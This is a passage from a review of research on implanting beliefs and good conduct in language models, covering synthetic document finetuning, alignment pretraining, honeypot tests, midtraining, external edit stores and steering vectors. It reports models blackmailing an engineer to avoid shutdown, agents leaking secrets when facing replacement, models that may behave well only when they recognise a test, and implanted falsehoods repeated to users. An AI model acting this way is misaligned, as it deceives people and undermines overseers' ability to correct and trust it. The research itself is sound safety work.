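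Longer reasoning didn't undo the beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and encouraged it to look for contradictions over as many as 1,200 tokens. It changed its position partway through at most 10% of the time. In the cake example, the model reasoned for nearly 1,000 tokens, acknowledged that 350°F is common advice, and still settled on 450°F. This may have more to do with reasoning models than with SDF, because developers don't usually train these models to question what they already believe.

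Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested whether training could make prompting more effective. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each document's fact in a special field of the prompt. They then put facts the model had never seen into that field. On simple questions, the original model treated the fact as its own knowledge in 9% of answers, compared with 86% after training on 10,000 facts. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the trained model came close to ordinary synthetic document finetuning, except for events after the training data ended. But when a user twice insisted that the fact was wrong, the trained model stood by it less often than models finetuned on documents about that one fact.

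Beliefs implanted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) hold up less well against documentary evidence than against argument. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, SDF models became much less likely to give the implanted answer. A false account swayed the original model about as easily, so models seem to be generally vulnerable to anything that looks authoritative. When SDF is used to correct a real error, an outdated web page could bring the error back. This risk matters most for agents that search the web on their own.

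### Looking inside the model

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to label statements as true or false. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on 200 statements about unrelated subjects and applied them to the implanted claims. After SDF, the probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, except for the most outlandish claims.

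Prompted models also did well on this test, although they readily dropped the same claims under pressure. Passing a standard probe is therefore weak evidence by itself. The difference reappeared when the researchers repeated the measurement with an instruction to doubt recent finetuning, which lowered the prompted model's score more than the SDF model's.

They therefore devised a harder test, using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the same model and added 20 subjects they hadn't implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects, then tested each probe on the one left out. They included the implanted true facts so that the probes couldn't succeed just by detecting which facts had come from synthetic documents. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all of the later events and three of the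 five earlier ones.

A probe's ability to detect implanted facts doesn't show that the model disbelieves them. One probe relied partly on a feature linked to hypothetical scenarios, which might indicate doubt, but it also relied on features linked to how normal or conventional something sounded. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may have been detecting their style. Because of the same quirk, models often stated the implanted belief when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs.

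### What makes it work

The best evidence for training on varied texts comes from an experiment that kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only their diversity. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well as models trained on varied documents when asked about the fact directly, but much worse when they had to apply it. A developer who tested only direct questions would miss this benefit of variety.

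The size of the change to the weights seems to matter less. Slocum and colleagues normally used rank-64 adapters, but rank-1 adapters also produced strong beliefs if training made ten passes over the documents. The number of documents does matter. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the obviously false facts benefited from more. With the amount of training held constant, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 had little effect on belief in plausible facts but reduced belief in one obviously false claim, about a programming practice, from 80% to 50%.

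To see which qualities mattered, the researchers took a set of poor documents and had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the universe context strengthened belief considerably, as did stating its claims more directly. Making them more realistic helped much less. It made no difference whether the claims were attributed to famous institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat, possibly because it made the documents more generic.

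Even labelling the documents as false had surprisingly little effect. The researchers added a notice to each one saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. This weakened belief in the obviously false facts but barely affected belief in the others. When asked, models could easily recognise that these documents were untrustworthy, but they didn't seem to use that ability during training.

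The belief did not form when the model was trained on example conversations with a system prompt telling it to pretend that the claim was true. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. A developer writing a correction can therefore use plainly artificial documents, but they should be consistent with one another and shouldn't present the correction as make-believe.

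### Claims that are hard to believe

Plausibility was the main limit on SDF. The table summarises how its implanted facts did in each class.

| Class | Use in tasks and reasoning | Under challenge | Harder probe test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously false | Weaker, especially in practical tasks | Several give way | Detected |
| Subtly false | Strong | Mostly hold | Detected |
| Earlier events | Strong | Mostly hold | Three of five escape |
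| Later events | Strong, but from a high starting point | Mostly hold | All escape |

The results for later events are less impressive than they look. The researchers chose real events that were surprising, so the original model often rated the false versions, in which nothing happened, as more likely. The scores also leave out replies in which models declined to answer direct questions about this period, which happened 20% of the time after SDF and 50% before.

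Results vary widely within the obviously false class. The cake model keeps using 450°F through a long chain of reasoning. The gravity model uses the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but can identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage about it. A baking temperature is a convention that could have been different, while the inverse square law is tied to much other physics that the documents don't change. The researchers found that the probability the original model gave to the false answer predicted success well, accounting for around 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. The model's own rating of the claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

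These results ought to encourage anyone correcting real errors, because a true correction usually fits with the rest of what the model has learned, whereas the false facts in these experiments conflicted with it. This is an inference, though, since Slocum and colleagues implanted true facts only as a control for their probes. A popular misconception could be harder to correct than an obscure mistake, because the pretraining data may contain thousands of documents that repeat it.

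Implanted beliefs were at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones across three open model families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The method also worked well on GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the study, using example conversations instead of documents. But GPT-4.1 is far behind today's leading systems. Sutradhar and Roger, whose own experiments used models of up to 27 billion parameters, expect that stronger prior knowledge and better introspection could make beliefs harder to install.

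### Damage to other knowledge

SDF can also disturb knowledge unrelated to the correction. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real people, places and things were real or fictional, and asked the same about famous fictions, such as Hogwarts, and names they had made up. Models finetuned on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell the real ones from the rest. Their scores on standard tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

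Other evidence is more reassuring. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to track a model's beliefs during this kind of training and reported that unrelated control beliefs stayed largely stable in Llama-3 8B. Sutradhar and Roger's SDF models also continued to register other false claims as false. Learning from convincing documents about things that don't exist may mainly damage a model's sense of what exists. If so, documents about true corrections might do less harm, but that would need to be tested.

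### Does the model believe it?

These results leave room to doubt that the model believes the implanted claim. In most of the tests, another language model judges whether an answer fits the false world or the true one, and the researchers exclude answers that fit neither clearly from the scores. The gravity example also shows that a model can act on a claim in one setting and reject it in another, and no set of tests can cover every setting.

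Training can also change what a model says about a fact without changing how firmly the model believes it. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their prompted model for acting on a fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. The model's scores rose on most belief tests, but they warn that it may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. SDF doesn't reward the model for passing a belief test, though the documents do train it to write as if the claim were true.

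One reply is that models which merely go along with a claim behave differently. When Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a false claim was true, it generally gave the false answer to direct questions, but reverted to the true one when told to scrutinise its reasoning or when the false answer would cause someone real harm. SDF models were much more likely to keep giving the false answer in scenarios involving such harm, at least for the subtle falsehoods and the earlier events.

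Researchers can also look for signs of disbelief inside the model. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they make the model more likely to output. They counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in these translations. The count was well above normal when the original model processed a false claim. When an SDF model processed its implanted claim, the count was about as low as for true facts the model had learned.

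That makes simple play-acting an unlikely explanation. But the lens detects only doubts that resemble those words, and researchers have tested it for this purpose only on small models. Even a firmly held belief may not have the effect a developer wanted, as with Jose and Stastny's documents on reward hacking. For factual corrections, it seems more useful to ask where the model acts on the new fact than whether it "really" believes it. The generality tests come closest to measuring where the model acts on it.

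### Honesty and trust

SDF implants beliefs deeply, which makes it attractive for corrections but also effective for deceiving people. A deployed model with an implanted falsehood would repeat it to users, invent supporting details, argue with anyone who objected, and in some cases keep asserting it even when the error was dangerous. Prompting a model to lie would be easier to discover, and the lie would be less persistent.

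Routinely planting false documents also raises an ethical concern, because it gives a capable model reason to distrust everything its developers tell it, including true statements about its own situation. Slocum and colleagues tested whether current models become harder to persuade when they learn about SDF. They trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' article before implanting the facts, and this made no difference. That answers, at least for now, the practical concern that SDF will stop working once models know about it. It doesn't address the ethical concern, and arguably makes it worse, since these models have no defence even when they know about the technique.

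The simplest reply is that this objection applies only to deliberate falsehoods, which SDF doesn't require. A developer correcting an error would write documents that are artificial but true. The developer could also label them as synthetic, since such notices substantially weakened only the least plausible claims.

Some researchers also defend training on false documents for limited purposes. Testers can make a model believe that nobody is watching, to see whether it misbehaves, or give it a known false belief to check whether auditors can find it. Sutradhar and Roger regard their version as a research tool, not as something for deployed models. This restriction keeps false answers away from the public, though later models would still have reason to be suspicious. Training a model meant for release on false documents about biological threats is harder to defend on grounds of honesty, and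 its supporters have to argue that the protection is worth the deception.

Documents about the model's own behavior are unusual because they may be false when the developer writes them but become true as a result of training the model on them. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trains models on synthetic documents that discuss the specification for how they should behave.

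## The case for adding examples of good conduct to the training data

Safety training can't cover every situation a model will meet. In the situations it misses, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, and some of that comes from science fiction and warnings about dangerous machines. If this causes bad conduct, a developer can improve what the model falls back on by adding texts in which AIs behave well. The developer doesn't have to remove the old texts or foresee each situation.

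Researchers call the fallback a pretraining prior. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of it as the range of good and bad behaviour that a pretrained model draws on when told to act as a particular character, such as an AI assistant. The paper calls behaviour misaligned when it goes against what developers intend, as when a model deceives them or resists being shut down.

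Developers can add good examples in two ways. Document training uses articles, stories and other ordinary-looking texts about AIs, much as SDF does to teach facts. Chat finetuning uses conversations in which the assistant responds well. Both can improve conduct, but only document training is aimed at the prior.

### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

Anthropic came to this idea after its own models misbehaved in tests. In 2025, Claude 4 and models from other companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations. Anthropic's training on conduct might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, the behaviour might have been a side effect of training for other skills, or the safety training might have had a gap, leaving the model to fall back on what it learned in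 pretraining.

The researchers think the misbehaviour came from a gap in safety training rather than from rewards that taught it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, whereas the blackmail test gave the model tools and let it act by itself. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Misbehaviour also became less common during further reinforcement learning, which would be odd if the rewards were teaching it. This last piece of evidence is weaker, because that run used only tasks meant to reduce harm, so the misbehaviour could still be a side effect of training for other skills.

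The result with the names suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the Claude character, but it doesn't show what determines the model's behaviour when it plays someone else. Showing that texts about AI are responsible requires changing those texts in the training data and checking whether the behaviour changes.

### Changing the texts about AI

Tice and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each model went through 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining, at a cost of about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip. The four main versions differed in their material about AI:

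- The unfiltered model used the web text as it was.
- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed discussion of AI and of sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the researchers filled the space with other documents from the same collection.
- The aligned model used the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. These made up about 1% of all tokens.
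- The misaligned model used the unfiltered text plus the same proportion of documents in which the AI acts badly.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with one good option and one bad but tempting option. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from texts on AI safety. The researchers generated matching synthetic documents for the 2,671 scenarios that came from articles and similar sources, with an average of about 2,800 of each kind per scenario. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from textbook chapters.

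Before any post-training, the unfiltered model chose the bad option on 45% of the article questions. Training on the aligned documents lowered this to 9%, and training on the misaligned ones raised it to 51%. On the textbook questions, the aligned documents lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, and the misaligned ones left it unchanged.

So the benefit of the good examples extended to questions that had no matching documents. But the textbook questions closely resemble the others, with the same author, the same two-option format and similar temptations. The aligned documents had little effect on the models' answers to questionnaires about broad personality traits, but they did lower scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues accept that the effect on general personality may be fairly narrow.

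### Adding good examples or filtering out bad ones

Filtering out web text about AI, without adding documents, reduced bad choices from 45% to 31% on the article questions and from 40% to 22% on the textbook questions. This is arguably cleaner evidence for the prior than the synthetic documents provide, because removing text can't train a model for the test. However, filtering helped much less than adding aligned documents. Doing both lowered the rate on the article questions to 4%, but after post-training the combination was not consistently better than adding documents alone.

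A likely reason is that filtering leaves the model with almost no examples of AIs facing hard choices. The filtered model's answers on the personality questionnaires moved closer to chance. The aligned documents often describe an AI that considers the bad option and turns it down.

The comparison gives addition an advantage over a blocklist, because the researchers wrote the documents with the article questions in mind. It also covers only conduct, not dangerous knowledge. Tice and colleagues think filtering may still be right for some texts, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

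The same researchers also tried adding fiction, including out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a kindly AI. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a steadfast AI companion. These stories worked far less well than the targeted documents. Perhaps too many of their tokens were about plot and scenery, or perhaps models this small can't generalize from a friendly companion in a story to a decision about deceiving their developers.

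### How late the examples can come

In this study, the filtered models and those that received synthetic documents throughout training require pretraining from scratch. The researchers also tested two ways of adding the documents later, with less compute. In one, they reused the unfiltered model's pretraining and added the documents only during midtraining. In the other, they trained the unfiltered model after midtraining on one billion more tokens, half from synthetic documents and half from repeated midtraining data. Both used about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly a tenth as many as the models that received the documents throughout. All the models then went through the same post-training.

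The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The last column gives results without a system prompt.

| Synthetic documents | Training required | Article questions (%) | Textbook questions (%) | Article questions after post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, unfiltered | Standard | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| None, filtered | From scratch | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Aligned, throughout | From scratch | 9 | 6 | 13 |
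| Aligned, midtraining only | Late stage | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Aligned, short final stage | Late stage | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Misaligned, throughout | From scratch | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | Late stage | 67 | 60 | 45 |
| Misaligned, short final stage | Late stage | 74 | 68 | 46 |

Adding the documents in the short final stage gave the most encouraging result for developers, because it had the largest effect before post-training and afterwards came close to the version that needed pretraining from scratch. Less of the effect remained after post-training when the documents were added in midtraining, but each version was run only once, so the difference between the two late options is uncertain. The aligned documents also lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

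With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates for the post-trained models were 34% for the unfiltered model and 9% for the one with aligned documents throughout. The benefit therefore persisted after this post-training, which consisted of finetuning on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers, with no reinforcement learning.

After post-training, however, the model that had seen misaligned documents throughout behaved better than the unfiltered one (27% compared with 35%), while the models that saw such documents late behaved worse. The first result conflicts with the idea that models simply imitate the AIs in their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

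They also tested Olmo 3 7B, an ordinary open model of similar size that was trained before these documents existed. Without a system prompt, it chose the bad option 15% of the time, the same rate as the model with the short final stage. Olmo 3 differs from these models in many other ways, but its score means the unfiltered model may have been a weak baseline, and more thorough conventional training might have achieved much of the same improvement.

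A developer with a finished chat model can add documents before post-training only by repeating that stage. Training the chat model directly on the documents can make it worse at telling fact from fiction, as Sutradhar and Roger found. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B this way on documents describing an AI with an unusual behaviour. Across four such behaviours, the average probability that the models assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%.

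Nutter and colleagues propose training the pretrained model on the documents and then adding the resulting change in weights, Δ, to the finished model:

θ\_new = θ\_post + Δ = θ\_base + Δ + (θ\_post − θ\_base)

Here θ\_base stands for the weights after pretraining and θ\_post for those after post-training. This might work because the right-hand side applies the document training first and then the post-training that the developer has already done. It is an approximation, since the new documents would have changed the effect of real post-training. With this method, the probability that the model assigned to Harry Potter being real fell to 25%. But on Llama 3.3 70B, the method taught the intended behaviour much less strongly than direct training did, scoring 43 out of 100 compared with 75. The unmodified model scored 27.

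### Conversations that give reasons

Anthropic's chat finetuning experiments began with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three honeypots, or tests that tempt a model to do wrong. These tests tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

Kutasov and colleagues first generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios (30 million tokens) and kept only those in which the assistant resisted. Finetuning on these only reduced the rate to 15%, even though every example showed the right behaviour in nearly the same situation as the test.

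They then generated new responses with an instruction added to the system prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still resisted in every transcript, but it more often explained why giving in would be wrong. In one example, it said that changing performance data would amount to falsifying records. Training on the best of these sets lowered the rate to about 3%, and increasing the set to 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

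The comparison keeps the action the same and mainly changes the explanation, so it is good evidence that reasons matter. The assistant gave these reasons in its visible response because the researchers had turned off its separate reasoning mode.

Training on scenarios so close to the test can stop the test from revealing misbehavior while leaving most of that misbehavior in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on synthetic honeypots, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Training on the plain honeypot transcripts also did not improve results on a broader automated assessment.

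For this reason, Kutasov and colleagues looked for examples that were less like the test. In their "difficult advice" conversations, the user faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The assistant has no tools and nothing at stake, and only gives thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations brought the honeypot rate to about 1%, matching the result from the 85-million-token honeypot set. The model also had the best overall score on the automated assessment.

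This success depended on more than the advice format. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely below Sonnet 4's starting rate. Skipping a similar revision of the users' questions made no clear difference.

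A wider range of safety training can also narrow the gap directly, without changing the prior. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts to chat-based reinforcement learning tasks. Behaviour on the honeypots improved somewhat faster, even though the tools were never useful for the tasks. This result supports the idea that Claude 4's safety training had a gap.

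### Documents and stories about Claude

The document experiments started with a pretrained model instead. The researchers trained it on synthetic texts and then on a small, generic set of conversations so that it could act as an assistant. They compared it with a model trained only on the conversations.

Fourteen million tokens of openly fictional stories about AIs acting in line with the constitution were enough to reduce misbehaviour on the honeypots significantly, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. A larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% of runs, even though none of the texts showed the model the test. The 19% isn't comparable with the 3% from chat finetuning, because the experiments had different starting points and the 3% is an average over three tests.

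Kutasov and colleagues also converted the documents into questions and answers to see whether the format mattered. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better, and made up less about it, than models trained on the questions and answers. The advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values, which are closer to a test of behaviour. The documents may have worked better because pretraining accustoms models to learning facts from documents, whereas a conversation full of unfamiliar claims might teach them that the assistant invents things.

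The researchers wanted to find out whether stories could convey a character's inner life, so they generated about 12,000 in which the AI shows what they call good mental health, for example by setting boundaries or managing self-criticism. Adding these to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological theme was necessary or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have been enough.

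Anthropic's results with stories seem to conflict with the poor results Tice and colleagues had with fiction. Anthropic's stories narrated the character's reasons for acting, and its models were more capable. Either difference might explain the conflict, but nobody has yet compared the two sets of stories on the same model.

A model could also learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. The experimental models that remembered more of the constitution also blackmailed less, which is reassuring. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. These models seem to have learned about a character called Claude from the documents more completely than they learned to be that character.

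### Documents that shape later finetuning

Model Spec Midtraining combines training on documents with chat finetuning. Its premise is that examples of good conduct are ambiguous, because many principles could have produced them. Li and colleagues therefore train the model on documents that explain the reasons behind the specification before training it on the examples.

They demonstrated the idea with a set of conversations that expressed cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have that preference because cream cheese is affordable or because it is American. The researchers wrote a specification for each explanation and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification. Then they finetuned both copies on the same conversations.

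The first copy came to prefer cheaper and more accessible options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both effects were stronger than when the researchers used the documents without the cheese conversations. Since both copies were finetuned on the same data, the documents must have determined what each copy learned from it. This is a toy example, but it is the clearest evidence that adding texts early can change what a model learns from later training.

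Li and colleagues then tried the method on scenarios in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can respond with harmful actions, such as leaking company secrets. The specification for this experiment discussed how fear of termination can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The finetuning conversations, by contrast, were simple exchanges of one question and one answer.

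Training on the documents and then finetuning on conversations that included written-out reasoning lowered the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% on Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% on Qwen3-32B. Finetuning without the documents lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%, and the documents alone were also much less effective than the combination. The researchers used models that had already been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't test the order of stages that the method recommends.

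The method also reduced the amount of finetuning data needed. With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many example conversations to reach the same result. Qwen3-32B needed about a sixtieth as many when the examples had no written-out reasoning, and a tenth as many when they did. These ratios don't count the documents, which developers also have to generate and train on. When Qwen3-32B had plenty of examples with reasoning, finetuning alone worked as well, with both approaches near zero. Developers with plenty of finetuning data might therefore gain little, although the test was by then too easy to show any remaining difference.

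The content of the specification also mattered. Some models trained on rules alone reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced the rate to 12%, while explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. This agrees with Anthropic's results on chat finetuning, where explanations also helped.

### Persistence through reinforcement learning

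Good examples added before post-training would be of little use if reinforcement learning erased their effect. To test whether it does, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. The first had only generic finetuning. The other three were trained on documents about the constitution, and then one received the same generic finetuning while the other two were trained on high-quality conversations, one on conversations about avoiding harm and the other on conversations about the model's own values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks designed to make models less harmful.

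The versions with document training started ahead and stayed ahead, and the researchers report that the documents and the reinforcement learning strengthened each other's effects. But the rewards in this experiment encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. A harder test would use rewards that favour different behaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage cheating.

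Conflicting training can be a serious problem. In one set of experiments in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), replacing 2% of the finetuning examples with ones that favoured a rival motive overrode the motive taught in midtraining.

### Tests by other developers

Most of the strongest results come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that it fixed its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* and the work on Model Spec Midtraining also share several authors. Anthropic's Claude experiments are hard for outsiders to repeat because they depend on pretrained models that the company hasn't released. The researchers acknowledge that other developers might not get the same results.

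Google DeepMind's interpretability team has tried similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash, using documents and conversations built around a list of desirable traits. It tested the models in four settings unlike the training conversations, including one in which the model plays a therapist and a simulated client tries to make it endorse delusions. Chat finetuning helped in all four, and document training helped in most, often adding to the benefit of finetuning. The final models showed no significant loss of ability.

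The document training took many weeks to get right, however, and early attempts severely damaged the model's abilities. The team suspects that starting from a pretrained model instead of a finished one helped. Its early models could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation, so the link Anthropic observed between recall and behaviour isn't automatic.

Google DeepMind also found that training on examples that each look fine can give a model unwanted behavior. In one dataset, the assistant asked for clarification whenever a request was vague. The finetuned model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" This failure of locality is harder to anticipate than the side effects of a factual edit because no single example contains the mistake. The team now searches each dataset for overrepresented patterns before training on it.

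In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, however, Korbak and colleagues trained a larger model on the synthetic documents from *Alignment Pretraining* and found that the effects faded in tests less similar to the documents.

### Recognising the test

A model might also behave well in a honeypot because it has detected the test, a possibility OpenAI raises for document training in general. Someone who had read thousands of stories about AIs resisting temptation would suspect a test if a scenario included an engineer's affair and an imminent shutdown, and a model trained on such stories may also identify it as a likely test. If the model behaves well only in scenarios it identifies this way, its honeypot score will improve while its conduct elsewhere stays the same.

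Anthropic used models whose pretraining ended before it published the blackmail scenario, so they couldn't have memorised it, but they could still have recognised the type of scenario. This objection applies less to the difficult advice conversations than to the honeypot transcripts, because the assistant in the advice conversations never faces temptation itself. It applies more to the documents in *Alignment Pretraining*, which describe AIs in the same situations that the article questions cover.

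## The case for corrections that can be attached and detached

A developer who discovers after release that a correction has damaged the model, as Google DeepMind's early document training did, would want to remove the correction and restore the old model. This is easy only if the correction was kept separate from the model's weights.

A separate correction is also easy to install and examine, whether it is a list of sentences, a vector or a file of weight changes. These advantages depend on the correction applying to the right inputs and no others.

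### A notebook outside the model

SERAC, the notebook of corrections that Eric Mitchell described in his interview, dates from 2022. Its numbers are history by now, but the design is still a clear example of an outside memory. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, surround a base model f with a store of edits written as text, a scope classifier g and a small counterfactual model h. When a question x arrives, the classifier estimates, for each stored edit, the probability that it bears on x. SERAC picks the edit with the highest probability, z\*, and returns

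- f(x), the base model's ordinary answer, if g(z\*, x) is below 0.5
- h(z\*, x), the counterfactual model's answer, if g(z\*, x) is 0.5 or more

The counterfactual model receives the question together with the edit, and its training has taught it to answer as if the edit were true.

Suppose an edit states that the USS Lawrence was a Gearing-class destroyer. The system should make the small inference needed to answer "false" to the claim that the ship was Paulding-class. Its answer to a nearly identically worded question about the USS Sumner should stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues tested questions of this difficulty on a model with 770 million parameters, with ten edits active at a time.

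| Method | Affected questions answered as intended (%) | Unaffected answers that changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 91.3 | 2.8 |
| MEND | 47.8 | 25.5 |
| Finetuning | 32.1 | 10.9 |
| Retrieved edit in the prompt | 27.8 | 2.7 |

With 75 edits, SERAC worked almost as well on easier questions as it did with one, while MEND failed almost completely. Each SERAC edit takes up about three kilobytes. Adding edits one by one produces exactly the same system as adding them all at once, so a developer can delete an old edit without leaving traces in the rest. This isn't true of successive ROME edits.

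An edit doesn't have to be a fact, either. The entry "Topic: vaccines, Sentiment: positive" was enough to turn a small chatbot that had called vaccines bad into one that called them great. (It also began to claim that it had been vaccinating its kids since they were little.)

The classifier is the weak part. On the harder questions that an edit should have affected, the counterfactual model was right 98.7% of the time when it was used, but the classifier recognised only 85.5% of those questions and sent the rest to the uncorrected base model. A slower classifier that reads the question and the edit together raised overall success to 98.3%, so a better classifier can fix much of this weakness for questions like these.

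The slower classifier was especially useful in a fact-checking task full of similar numbers, such as two different counts of coronavirus deaths. It reduced the share of answers that changed when they should have stayed the same, from about 25% to between 7% and 10%, depending on the version. But it still applied an edit to about 29% of the closely related claims it should have left alone. Such mistakes matter because the small model contains little information beyond its edits. It scored 4% on closely related ship questions that it should never have received.

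How much a missed question matters depends on the fault. An occasional outdated answer is a nuisance if the notebook contains the name of a new prime minister, but if it contains an instruction to refuse questions about a weapon, a hostile user can keep rephrasing. If each attempt independently has a 14.5% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 79% of the time. Independence is my simplifying assumption, and the figure would be higher for a user who learns from failures and lower for one who repeats the same trick.

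The store of corrections also grows. In the Stanford HAI interview, Mitchell suggested emptying it periodically by training a copy of the model to imitate the base model and store together. This clears the store, but the old corrections are then in the copy's weights and can no longer be detached.

### Corrections in the prompt

A simpler design omits the counterfactual model. It retrieves the relevant correction and adds it to the base model's prompt, as many systems with an outside database do. This worked badly in 2022, as the table's last row shows, in a comparison that kept SERAC's classifier and changed only the model that read the edit. That base model had learned to answer trivia questions, not to revise its answers using a note. Today's chat models are far better at using what is in their prompts, though Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandon prompted beliefs when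 challenged.

Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to believe whatever fact appears in a special field of its prompt. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, aims for deeper belief while keeping the correction detachable. A developer can add a new fact by writing a sentence in the field and withdraw it by deleting the sentence. Training on only 100 facts produced most of the gain, raising belief in unseen facts to 65%.

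Models trained on the documents alone still showed the effect strongly when the field was absent. To limit the effect to the field, the researchers added ordinary requests to the training data, answered by the original model, in which the field was missing, empty or irrelevant to the question. They also had to keep the learning rate low, because higher rates made the model believe the training facts without any field. With both changes, the model kept most of its ability to distinguish real things from invented ones, which ordinary SDF had damaged.

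Models still abandon these beliefs more easily under push-back than beliefs from ordinary SDF. The user in that test only claims that reliable sources disagree and offers no evidence, so the model has no good reason to change its belief. A user who remembers the old fact could get the model to abandon a true correction in the same way.

The training may also work less well on larger models. After training, Qwen3.6-27B, the largest model in the study, acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of its answers. Sutradhar and Roger count such citations as failures because they want the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. A developer correcting a real error might well prefer citations, because they show readers where the answer came from. And if citations are acceptable, it's less clear that the special training is worth the trouble.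 In the researchers' early experiments with misbehaving agents, the field didn't clearly work better than the same text in an ordinary system prompt.

### How steering works

A steering vector does without text while the model runs. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, build one from two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They run the model on each prompt, record the hidden states h₊ and h₋ at a chosen layer, and take the difference:

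v = h₊ − h₋

While the model processes a user's prompt, they add a multiple of this difference at the same layer and let the remaining layers continue as usual:

h′ = h + αv

The subtraction is meant to cancel what the two prompts share and keep what distinguishes them. With the love vector, GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. The method required no training or labelled data, only a search for a good layer (usually a middle one) and a good α (typically between 3 and 15). Turner and colleagues reported the best results at the time for reducing toxic text, with little effect on unrelated tasks.

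Subtracting one prompt's vector from another's doesn't fully cancel what the prompts share. Subtracting "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly" produces a vector that makes the model talk about weddings, even though both prompts mention them. A developer can't reliably tell from the two prompts what the difference will contain, and has to steer the model with it to see the effect. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) does this systematically by extracting basis vectors, steering with each one separately, and having another language model infer from the changed responses what each vector represents.

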